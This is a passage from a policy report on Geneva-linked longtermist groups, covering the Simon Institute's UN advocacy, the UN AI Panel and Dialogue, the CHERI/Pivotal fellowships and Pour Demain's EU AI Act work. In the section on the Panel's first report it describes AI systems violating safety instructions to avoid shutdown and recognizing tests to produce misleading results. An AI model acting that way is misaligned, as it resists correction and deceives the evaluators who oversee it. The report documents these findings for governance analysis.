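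Stauffer and colleagues think the central parts of governments should probably deal with catastrophic risks, because disaster agencies already have enough to do. The Sendai process mainly reaches those agencies, so the report's recommendation raises the question of whether the institute chose the right forum.

### What governments kept in the declaration

The first draft of the United Nations' *Political declaration of the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023) went out on 6 March. It called for more attention to new and future risks, including the harmful effects of "rapid technological change and artificial intelligence", and mentioned the benefit of present and future generations. The drafters marked both passages as new language. Other ideas close to the institute's, such as hazards that trigger one another and the use of strategic foresight, came from an earlier General Assembly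 resolution.

On 18 May governments adopted the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the High-Level Midterm Review* (2023), without a vote. It no longer included the warning about AI or the reference to future generations, and neither it nor the first draft mentioned existential or global catastrophic risk. The declaration kept to the framework's priorities and, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports, stressed links with agreements on climate and biodiversity. It therefore overlaps with the institute's general interest in preparedness and better governance, but not with its particular concern for AI or people who do not exist yet.

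The draft's wording resembles the title of Stauffer's study, but this is weak evidence that the study influenced the draft, because UN resolutions had used the phrase "rapid technological change" for years. The joint report came out four months after the declaration, too late to affect it. It is also unknown which governments wanted the passages removed. Many delegations had more immediate problems than AI, and a government that cannot warn its people about floods has good reason to give AI a lower priority. Delegates heard that only two of the framework's seven targets were improving, and some described countries that struggle to collect basic data or respond to small disasters.

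### Whether texts that bind nobody are worth the effort

A commenter on the institute's first-year report doubted that the UN matters much. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, their 2010 treaty on nuclear weapons, outside the UN, and the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget. The commenter had also tried and failed to find out how much the UN's Sustainable Development Goals had changed American aid spending. The commenter remarked that UNDRR's stated interest in learning more about catastrophic risks committed the office to almost nothing.

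The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance describes the UN as a source of symbols with some power to set agendas, and does not claim that the UN can compel anyone. The institute argues that officials can design good measures much more easily once they share an understanding of the risk. A UN agenda can then influence national priorities, help identify allies, and perhaps lead to treaties or to new development goals after 2030.

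The disaster-risk work partly supports this reply. In 2021 the UN secretary-general's report *Our Common Agenda* warned of existential risks. The philosopher Toby Ord and staff from two other organizations had helped introduce the term through contacts in the secretary-general's office. Stauffer and colleagues then cited that report as a reason for their own. UNDRR's interest also proved more serious than the commenter expected. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey behind the joint report, so the work may have cost the UN office little. But UNDRR and the science council later commissioned a follow-up review, which appeared in May 2025.

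All of this happened among UN staff and researchers, who can adopt a concept without asking governments. When governments had to agree on a text, they took AI out. Non-binding texts can lead to binding ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights created no legal obligations in 1948, but the General Assembly adopted two treaties based on it 18 years later. Governments had voted for the declaration's wording, though, and the institute had not yet persuaded them to approve wording on AI. It tried again in the negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, where AI was on the agenda from the start.

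## The UN's AI panel and dialogue, and who shaped them

Governments removed AI from the Sendai declaration in May 2023, but within two and a half years they had created two UN bodies on AI. The Scientific Panel assesses the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue brings governments together to discuss it. Both developed from proposals that Secretary-General António Guterres made in 2021.

### From *Our Common Agenda* to the Global Digital Compact

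In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed an emergency platform that would automatically bring governments and UN agencies together when a large enough global shock occurred. He also wanted regular reports on global risks and an envoy for future generations. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the idea of a compact on digital technology comes from the same report.

Governments took up these proposals in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. In its opening paragraphs, they warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", words that do not appear in the Sendai declaration from 16 months earlier. Their commitments were weaker than this warning, however. Instead of agreeing to an automatic platform, they asked the secretary-general to consider ways of improving the UN's response to shocks, and they only took note of the proposed envoy.

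The proposals on AI fared better. In 2023 Guterres convened the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all countries. Governments included both in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact.

*Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (SebastianSchmidt, 2024) summarizes the Simon Institute's reply to the first draft of the Compact. The institute praised the draft for proposing four new mechanisms instead of vague principles. But it objected that the draft treated AI as a single technology, set no "red lines" (thresholds beyond which a risk is unacceptable) and left open where and how governments would make decisions about AI. The final Compact contains no red lines either.

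### What changed during the negotiations

The Compact left the design of the two bodies to a separate negotiation, which Costa Rica and Spain led in 2025. Governments went through the first draft five times and the second three times, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

One difficulty was who should choose the scientists. The March draft provided for a committee of 20 experts, whom the secretary-general would appoint, and a second body of 40, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). By May the draft had a single panel of 40, and CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes an independent committee that would select its members. Governments would nominate and elect half of this committee, and the secretary-general would appoint the rest. By June the draft had dropped the selection committee,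 and the secretary-general would instead recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint.

The United Nations' June draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), still differed from the final text in several ways. A UN draft from July was closer.

| Point | Draft of 4 June | Draft of 17 July | Resolution of 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
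| Panel's working groups | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Panel's updates to the General Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Limit on members with the same background | None | Two per affiliation | Two per affiliation or nationality |
| Open-source software, open data and open AI models as a theme of the Dialogue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planned result on AI governance | A chapter in the Compact's review | Negotiations on a declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

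The rules for the Panel became stricter over the summer, while the planned result of the Dialogue became vaguer in the last six weeks. A declaration, though not binding, would have required each government to accept or reject particular wording.

Governments also limited both bodies to civilian AI, so the Panel cannot assess AI in nuclear command, which Denise Garcia considers the most dangerous use. Talks on autonomous weapons continue separately.

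The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), does not mention catastrophic risk, existential risk or loss of control over AI. The Panel's mandate covers "opportunities, risks and impacts", and the Dialogue's themes include safe AI and human oversight. Diplomats who wanted the UN to examine catastrophic risks may have done well not to insist on naming them, because the general wording left the scientists to decide whether to cover them.

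### How the two bodies work

The Panel reviews existing studies rather than doing its own research. It publishes one summary report a year, which can inform policy but is not allowed to recommend any, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, and no UN office reviews or approves the Panel's findings.

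The Assembly voted to appoint the members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. Two of the members are nonetheless American, and two are Chinese. Of the four countries where the seven organizations are based, only Belgium has a member. In March the Panel elected its chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

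The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil-society groups take part alongside governments. The Panel presents its report, and the two ambassadors who chair the meeting write a summary. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules.

The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027. The chairs of that session will then consult governments on common understandings about AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue either body on its present terms. The Panel's scientists serve until February 2029, so the Panel could continue after the Dialogue, to which it reports, has ended.

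### The Panel's first report

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One danger is that people without special training could misuse AI to do harm through cyberattacks, biotechnology or financial manipulation.

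The other danger is that people lose control of AI systems. The Panel found no reliable method for controlling highly autonomous AI. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence that some have not. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

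The Panel adds that leading systems are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. This weakens the most obvious safeguard, testing a system before release, because a good result may mean either that the system is safe or that it recognized the test and behaved accordingly.

The laboratory results show what AI systems can do under conditions that researchers set up, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. The executive summary gives no probability of a catastrophe and does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The chairs were blunter in the press release, United Nations (2026). Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Bengio's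 statement is easier to defend than a forecast because it does not estimate how likely the harm is.

The members endorsed the report only broadly, and none had to agree with every point. Still, scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran put their names to a warning about losing control of AI. Diplomats from the same countries might have spent months arguing over such a warning, or removed it.

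The Panel also says that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. It reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would be three to eight times longer by the time the next annual report comes out. The Panel intends to publish updates in between, but the briefs announced so far cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of existing rules, not loss of control.

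### The Simon Institute's requests beside the resolution

In 2021 the founders of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance decided against making policy recommendations of their own. The institute began making them two years later with *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a submission on large general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, whose developers cannot reliably make them follow human values. According to Digital Watch, in 2025 the institute also made recommendations on the design of the Panel and the Dialogue, wrote a report on their structure and ran workshops to support the negotiations. Digital Watch does not detail the recommendations, but the institute's 2023 submission and its reply to the Compact's first draft show what it had asked for before those negotiations began.

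| The institute's request, 2023–2024 | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| A UN programme to build AI expertise, with scholarships for specialists from poorer countries | Capacity is a theme of the Dialogue, but there are no scholarships |
| Expert advice balanced with democratic input | Experts on the Panel; governments, companies and civil society in the Dialogue |
| Safety standards that are compatible across countries | Compatibility of governance approaches is a theme, but there are no standards |
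| A clear place for international decisions on AI | A place for discussion |
| An international forum on auditing AI systems | Absent |
| Common reporting of AI incidents | Absent |
| Red lines | Absent |
| Separate treatment of narrow and advanced AI | Absent |

The requests that were similar to something in the resolution were also the least distinctive. Many developing countries wanted help building capacity, regardless of the institute's advice. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, wanted a broader range of experts on the Panel than on the Advisory Body, including some with "pro-innovation" views. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) asked for working groups and an annual report timed for the Dialogue, and the resolution provides for both.

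The institute studied other organizations' submissions before writing its own, so that it could complement them. Its more unusual ideas are therefore the best test of its influence, because it would have a good claim to some of the credit if governments adopted them. One was a forum on auditing, modelled on one the International Atomic Energy Agency runs for nuclear regulators, but governments did not adopt it.

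The stricter rules on conflicts of interest are just as hard to attribute. On 17 June 2025 the campaign group Global Partners Digital published *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, which questioned whether the two bodies would be transparent and effective. A month later, disclosure of conflicts of interest was compulsory. The paper may have contributed to this change, but dozens of governments and other groups were commenting on the same drafts.

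The institute may have had more influence than the comparison suggests. It trained diplomats in Geneva and New York and advises some policymakers privately, with no public record. A negotiator who had learned about the subject at a workshop might have defended the Panel's independence without using the institute's wording. Only the negotiators could confirm this, and none has done so publicly.

Unlike the resolution, the Panel's later report distinguishes narrow systems built for a single task from general-purpose ones. It concentrates on the latter, much as the institute had wanted. However, the distinction is common among AI researchers, and Bengio and his colleagues probably did not need the Geneva institute to suggest it.

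The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), another of the seven organizations, wanted the Dialogue to measure "autonomy gaps", the differences between how much independence the law allows an AI system and how much the system has in practice. In its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, CFG asked the chairs to commit to three things before the New York session: a group of government experts on common auditing methods, regular reporting to UN agencies on human rights, labour and education, and a public register of each country's gaps. It also proposed a permanent rapporteur for future generations.

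The first of these resembles the auditing forum the Simon Institute requested three years earlier. It is probably the centre's most useful idea, because countries cannot rely on each other's safety tests unless they test in comparable ways. The register is less realistic, because it would require governments to publish evidence that their own laws are failing.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in a Geneva convention centre. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by the German political foundation FES, puts attendance at around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) puts it at over 2,000.

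Guterres warned about the speed of AI's development, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the spread of AI-generated lies. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Two years earlier, the Simon Institute had noted the absence of red lines from the draft Compact. Guterres was now asking for them, though he had no power to impose them.

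*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that priorities already differed before the meeting. In consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Putting capacity-building first makes sense for a government whose citizens have little access to AI, since being left behind is a more immediate risk than losing control. But it also means that catastrophic risk has to compete for attention in a forum that meets for two days a year.

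In September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The United States later sent a working-level delegation to Geneva. Katie Strickland, also from the White House, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission, by contrast, stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

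China was meanwhile building its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025. Later in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. China presented itself as a partner that would help other countries develop their own AI. The signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, some specialists thought the project was more about appearances than commitments.

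The most direct discussion of catastrophe took place at a side event, where the Red Cross committee and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) brought experts together to discuss a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. They presented a study of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU, which found some common ground on testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) had already argued that the major powers were beginning to agree on the worst dangers. Similar domestic policies would make an agreement easier, but they do not mean that the United States or China would accept inspections by the other.

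The Dialogue's main product was a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Costa Rica suggested aiming for minimal compatibility between national approaches by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. If governments make their incident reports compatible, the result will be close to what the Simon Institute requested, though many others will have asked for it by then too.

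Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. The Assembly created the Dialogue, so his successor cannot abolish it, but Chatham House warns that it could lose priority.

### Whether shared evidence leads to rules

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the Advisory Body, argues for starting with science in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). She considers technical consensus necessary for any global commitment on AI and cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the best-known precedent. The IPCC's timeline supports her argument, since governments set it up in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992.

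"Necessary" is too strong, though, because governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer before scientists had fully settled what caused the hole over Antarctica. The climate precedent is also partly discouraging, because shared evidence helped governments agree on a treaty but did not make them willing to bear the cost of solving the problem. The world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the IPCC's first report.

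The two panels also differ in whether governments must approve their work. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and sometimes weakens them, but makes it awkward for those governments to dispute the findings later. The AI Panel needs no such approval, so it could publish a warning about loss of control within four months, but a government that dislikes the warning can ignore it more easily.

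The Panel's independence from AI developers matters too, as well as its independence from governments. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that the Panel has not shown how it secures its independence, and they are concerned about its reliance on evidence from AI developers. This reliance is hard to avoid because the companies know most about their own systems, but the Panel could state which findings outsiders have been able to check.

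The main objection to the Dialogue is that it does not constrain the leading AI states. The Panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. An agreement among the other 191 UN members would therefore cover roughly a tenth of that computing power. Chatham House accepts that the UN process cannot constrain the two powers and sees its value in helping other countries coordinate.

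Those countries have more influence than their share of computing power suggests. Participants at the side event on extreme risks pointed out that countries that buy AI, or supply energy and components for it, can set conditions. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. A coalition of such countries could require safety tests for any model sold in their markets, and a common scientific report would help them agree on what to test. But these tests would come too late if a company lost control of a system before selling it, so rules on sales cannot replace an agreement that covers development in the United States and China.

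## The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative and the case for training researchers

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) tried to train more experts who could advise diplomats and legislators on catastrophic risks. It paid students to spend a summer researching these risks with a mentor.

### Why a summer of research might matter

A fellowship can achieve a lot by changing only a few careers. Suppose 20 fellows each work for eight weeks, or about three years in total. If two of them then spend 20 years in the field and would otherwise have done something else, the programme has added 40 years of research. A report that takes three years to write might change a law, but most reports don't. The two researchers could also train others.

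This argument assumes that the field can use more people. In *May 2021* (2021), the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants to longtermist projects, two fund managers disagreed about what was holding back AI safety research. Adam Gleave thought that beginners were arriving faster than experienced researchers could mentor them. Oliver Habryka thought it mattered more to find ways of making progress on poorly defined questions, because new researchers already struggled to find anything useful to do. Gleave also said he would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work than eleven who each produce one, since people in a larger field spend more time keeping each other informed.

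Mentors can help a beginner choose a manageable question, which partly meets Habryka's worry, but a fellowship also takes mentors' time, which Gleave considered scarce. The best evidence for the approach in 2021 came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that most of the group's impact had come from training people who went on to do good work there and elsewhere, although it had also published useful reports. This was one grant-maker's impression, and a centre that employs people for years may train them much better than a summer programme can.

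### The fellowship in Switzerland

Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva, the local effective altruism group, planned the first programme, in 2021, for up to ten students over six weeks. It became part of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), which hoped to involve professors as well as students.

Ozzie Gooen evaluated the first grant for the fund and considered it fairly safe because the programme was small and EA Geneva had run events without notable problems. He was less sure about the people, because Nederlof still needed more advisers and it was unclear how many promising students were at Swiss universities and would not choose a competing summer programme abroad. Gooen also said that EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, but that they "typically leave Geneva", largely because the organizations they want to work for are elsewhere.

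CHERI avoided part of the problem in its first summer by looking beyond Switzerland. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had cancelled its summer programme, and other programmes ran out of places and referred students to CHERI. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for four of these students. The fund was unsure how good such a new programme would be, but thought some students would learn just from having a structure for their research.

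In 2022 CHERI took 21 fellows for eight weeks and paid each about 6,000 Swiss francs. They worked mostly from home and met for an opening week and a closing weekend. Applicants submitted either a one-page project or five possible research questions. Second-round applicants had an interview and answered questions that tested their reasoning. Similar programmes at Stanford and Cambridge that summer each attracted far more applicants.

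| Programme | Applicants | Fellows | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI, 2022 | about 80 | 21 | 26% |
| Stanford, 2022 | about 325 | 33 | 10% |
| Cambridge, 2022 | about 650 | 24 | 4% |
| Pivotal Research (CHERI's successor), 2026 | roughly 800, estimated from its acceptance rate | about 25 | 3% |

These numbers support Gooen's doubt about supply, since Cambridge had eight times as many applicants for about the same number of places. However, CHERI was also looking for a different kind of student. Naomi Nederlof later explained that the organizers chose some applicants because they knew little about existential risk. An applicant who already planned a career in the field could probably get into another programme, whereas a newcomer might lose interest or take up work they would never otherwise have considered. Most of the newcomers heard about CHERI through Swiss university newsletters,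 which a programme in California or England would have had little reason to use.

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative brought its whole fellowship to Geneva in 2023. It particularly wanted fellows interested in governance that year because it had close connections with policy organizations. Geneva suited this focus because many diplomats work there.

The fellows chose varied subjects. The posts collected in EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* include a 2021 essay on what economists could contribute to preventing pandemics, and a model by Benedikt Schmidt of how ambiguity aversion affects efforts to reduce existential risk. Nobody knows the odds of most existential catastrophes, so donors with ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown, may prefer charities with well-measured results. A 2022 post lists many ways to improve decision-making in institutions. In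 2023 Yannick Mühlhäuser wrote about the risks of governing space badly and about the "long reflection", the idea that humanity should work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

Gooen had not expected summer projects to be of much direct use and saw them mainly as a hint of what the students might do later. That is a fair standard for eight weeks' work by a beginner, but it means judging the programme by its fellows' careers.

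### What fellows' careers can and cannot show

In 2022 the three programmes asked their fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average answer was about 80 per cent at the start and had not measurably risen by the end. CHERI's fellows started less committed than the others and changed their minds more. Four of them became much less sure, and the largest increase in any of the programmes was also at CHERI. This fits Nederlof's account of admitting riskier candidates, but the organizers could match the first and last answers of only 25 people across all three programmes.

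The programmes may have had an effect even though the average did not change, because the fellows first answered after winning a place, and their 80 per cent may already have included the help they expected from the fellowship. The four disappointed fellows are not necessarily a failure, because someone who learns in eight weeks that research doesn't suit them avoids finding out during a doctorate.

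Fellows thought they had gained slightly more research skill than they would have from an academic internship of the same length, but they felt no more comfortable about taking on a long research project. They benefited more clearly from the contacts they made. Those who spent at least part of the summer together finished with about ten people they could ask for a career favour, compared with four for those who worked entirely online. CHERI's single week and weekend together seem to have been enough to produce most of this benefit.

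Because the starting figure is so high, a list of successful alumni can overstate a programme's effect. If 100 people each have an 80 per cent chance of a career in the field before they apply, about 80 will end up there even without a fellowship, so a programme that did nothing for them could still truthfully report about 80 successes.

By April 2026, Pivotal Research had 129 alumni from seven cohorts, three of which CHERI ran in Switzerland. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli et al., 2026) lists some of their later employers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. A few alumni founded organizations, and others began doctorates at Oxford, Stanford, the Swiss technical university EPFL and Max Planck. The announcement does not say how many alumni went to each place or how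 many left the field.

Pivotal also offers up to six months of further funding after the fellowship, and about 70 per cent of recent fellows had taken it up by late 2025. This shows that Pivotal thought their projects worth continuing, but it is weaker evidence about their careers, because they had not yet had to find an employer. Fellows rate the programme's quality 8.8 out of 10, but Häberli and colleagues themselves do not take this score too seriously, since satisfaction is easy to game and differs from research impact.

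The problem gets harder as a programme becomes more popular and can select more strictly. Pivotal accepts 3 per cent of applicants, so it presumably picks people who would have done well anyway. Similarly, Gleave expected that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to doctoral students had mostly helped them start sooner and had seldom changed what they did in the long run.

The same difficulty affects MATS, a larger AI safety fellowship that had about 2,200 applicants for 120 places in summer 2026. An analysis by MATS (2026) treats its alumni survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because successful alumni were more likely to reply. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé or a reference may only help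 a fellow get a job that an equally able person would otherwise have taken, in which case the field gains little.

A better test would compare the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of fellows who narrowly got one. Pivotal has several hundred applicants for each round, which is enough for this comparison, especially if it combined several years. Many of those it turned away will have joined another fellowship, but the comparison would still be useful because a funder needs to know what Pivotal adds when MATS and others already exist. Pivotal's announcements contain no such comparison.

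### From Geneva to London

CHERI changed its name to Pivotal Research in April 2024 because it no longer worked only in Switzerland. Nederlof became an adviser, and Tobias Häberli and Tilman Räuker took over as directors. The fellowship moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that also housed the training organization BlueDot Impact and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

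The organizers found Switzerland's network too small and wanted fellows to spend the summer among many people working on the same problems. They had also learned that a fellowship is a poor way to build such a community from nothing, because it runs for one season and most fellows then leave. Access to mentors mattered less, because Pivotal Research expected most fellows to meet their mentors online wherever they were.

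A reader of the announcement objected that London and Cambridge already had similar programmes, so a fellowship on the continent would add more. Häberli largely agreed with the reader's list of advantages and drawbacks and was still considering projects outside the established centres. The objection applies most strongly to the newcomers Nederlof had wanted. Pivotal continued to encourage applicants with little experience, but a Swiss student who has just read about existential risk in a university newsletter now competes with several hundred people from around the world.

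The move to London is at most part of the reason applications have grown since 2022. Interest in AI has risen enormously over the same period, and the fellowship now concentrates on it. The programme is also more generous than it was. Fellows receive £6,000 or £8,000 for nine weeks, meet their mentor every week and have a research manager who helps when they get stuck. From August to October 2026 Pivotal ran its first separate fellowship on defence against biological threats, and Tobias Häberli has announced an AI safety programme of at least 15 weeks that starts in January 2027. A longer stay may partly fix a problem the organizers saw in Geneva, where fellows left just as they were getting to know people.

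### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk, an older research group, moved its headquarters from continental Europe to London in 2019. It grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss non-profit that had offices in Basel and later Berlin. The center studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, for example from conflicts between advanced AI systems.

Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave two reasons for the move: to attract and keep staff more easily, and to collaborate with researchers in London and Oxford. The team had only six people, so a single departure would have been a serious loss. According to *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, spending per employee rose because London was much more expensive to live in and the group gave up free office space in Berlin. Some supporters disagreed with the decision and thought the group had not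 considered it carefully. The group attributed this impression to its own poor communication.

The move became permanent in stages, as a new British charity took over the research in 2021 and 2022 and the Swiss foundation went into liquidation in December 2024. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* shows that the non-profit Macroscopic Ventures still helps fund the work from Switzerland.

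The Center on Long-Term Risk also runs a summer fellowship, which had ten fellows in 2024. Most of the researchers the center hired over four years had first been summer fellows, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship*. These hires are better evidence of a useful programme than a list of alumni, because the center had watched the fellows work for two months before hiring them. A fellow who did well at CHERI in Geneva, by contrast, could not expect it to offer a research post at the end of the summer.

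### Whether continental Europe can keep such researchers

Both organizations moved to be near other people in a small field. Each group that goes to London gives others more reason to follow and leaves fewer colleagues for anyone who stays in Basel, Berlin or Geneva. Each move can be sensible for the group that makes it, even if the continent ends up with too few researchers.

Two moves are still weak evidence about a whole continent, particularly because both groups came out of effective altruism and wanted to work near its British organizations. Anders Sandberg moved in the opposite direction, from Oxford to the Institute for Futures Studies. The Simon Institute has stayed in Geneva because the diplomats it advises are there. London also has a disadvantage for continental Europeans who want to go on to a doctorate, because Britain offered little funding to foreign students after Brexit,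 as Gleave noted in 2021. Continental Europe can evidently keep researchers when it offers them jobs, and more summer programmes would not make up for a lack of jobs.

Häberli said in 2024 that only the fellowship, not all of Pivotal, had left Switzerland. EA Switzerland has two full-time organizers and local groups in Basel, Bern, Geneva, Lausanne and Zurich, and the Simon Institute and Pour Demain employ a few people to work on policy. A student in Lausanne can still learn about existential risk at a local meeting and may find a professor there to supervise a doctorate, but has to apply to London for the summer of research that CHERI once offered in Switzerland.

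## Pour Demain and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

While CHERI's fellowship moved to London, the Swiss think tank Pour Demain expanded into the EU. Its 2024 job advertisement *Operations Lead* lists offices in Bern, Brussels and Berlin, and work on AI, biosecurity and international cooperation. The organization was evidently still small, since it wanted one person to handle some mix of finances, fundraising, events and computer systems, working one to five days a week.

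Pour Demain's early work focused on Switzerland. In 2022 David Marti and Luca Schaufelberger wrote a white paper on monitoring AI and argued in the newspaper NZZ that Switzerland needed a clearer view of the technology. Marti had studied physics and worked at the Swiss environment office. According to his author page at Weblaw, a Swiss legal publisher, he and three co-authors followed the white paper in 2023 with a study of AI in Swiss critical infrastructure. One co-author, Tobias Häberli, later became a director of Pivotal Research. This is a personal link to the effective-altruism community, but it doesn't show that Pour Demain grew out of that community.

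Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must follow its AI Act even though Switzerland is not a member, so Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, has good reason to work in Brussels. Jimmy Farrell leads that work and concentrates on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. He also sits on an expert group on AI incidents at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

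The best argument for working on legal detail is that a few words can decide what a company has to do. If a rule says developers "will" let outsiders test a model, they have to find testers and give them access, but if it says "may", they can do all the testing themselves. An official who needs workable wording within two weeks may take it from whoever has it ready. But companies can supply wording too, and they know things about their own models that the official needs to learn.

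### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not cover general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by use, banning a few, such as social scoring, and setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. A model that can write both poems and computer code has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme. The gap became hard to ignore after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", as they were then called.

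European companies objected at once in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* and the other EU institutions, warning that the Parliament's text would regulate these models heavily whatever their use and endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. In the autumn Spain, which was negotiating on behalf of the national governments, proposed stricter rules for only the most powerful models. The talks deadlocked on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused binding rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that the three governments wanted codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

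The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the two levels but weakened the rules overall. A group of AI experts warned the German government that a law that did not cover foundation models would be a historic failure. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and additional duties for the most capable.

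The three governments lost on the main point but got some of what they wanted. The duties are law, but a voluntary code fills in most of the detail. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

### Which models carry the extra duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties.

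The extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on the same data takes about 1.08 × 10^25, which exceeds it.

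A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. The provider can try to show that the model is not that dangerous despite reaching it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. This flexibility matters because researchers disagree about how well training compute indicates risk.

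The provider's main duties are then to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. The Act contains little detail on how to do this.

### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

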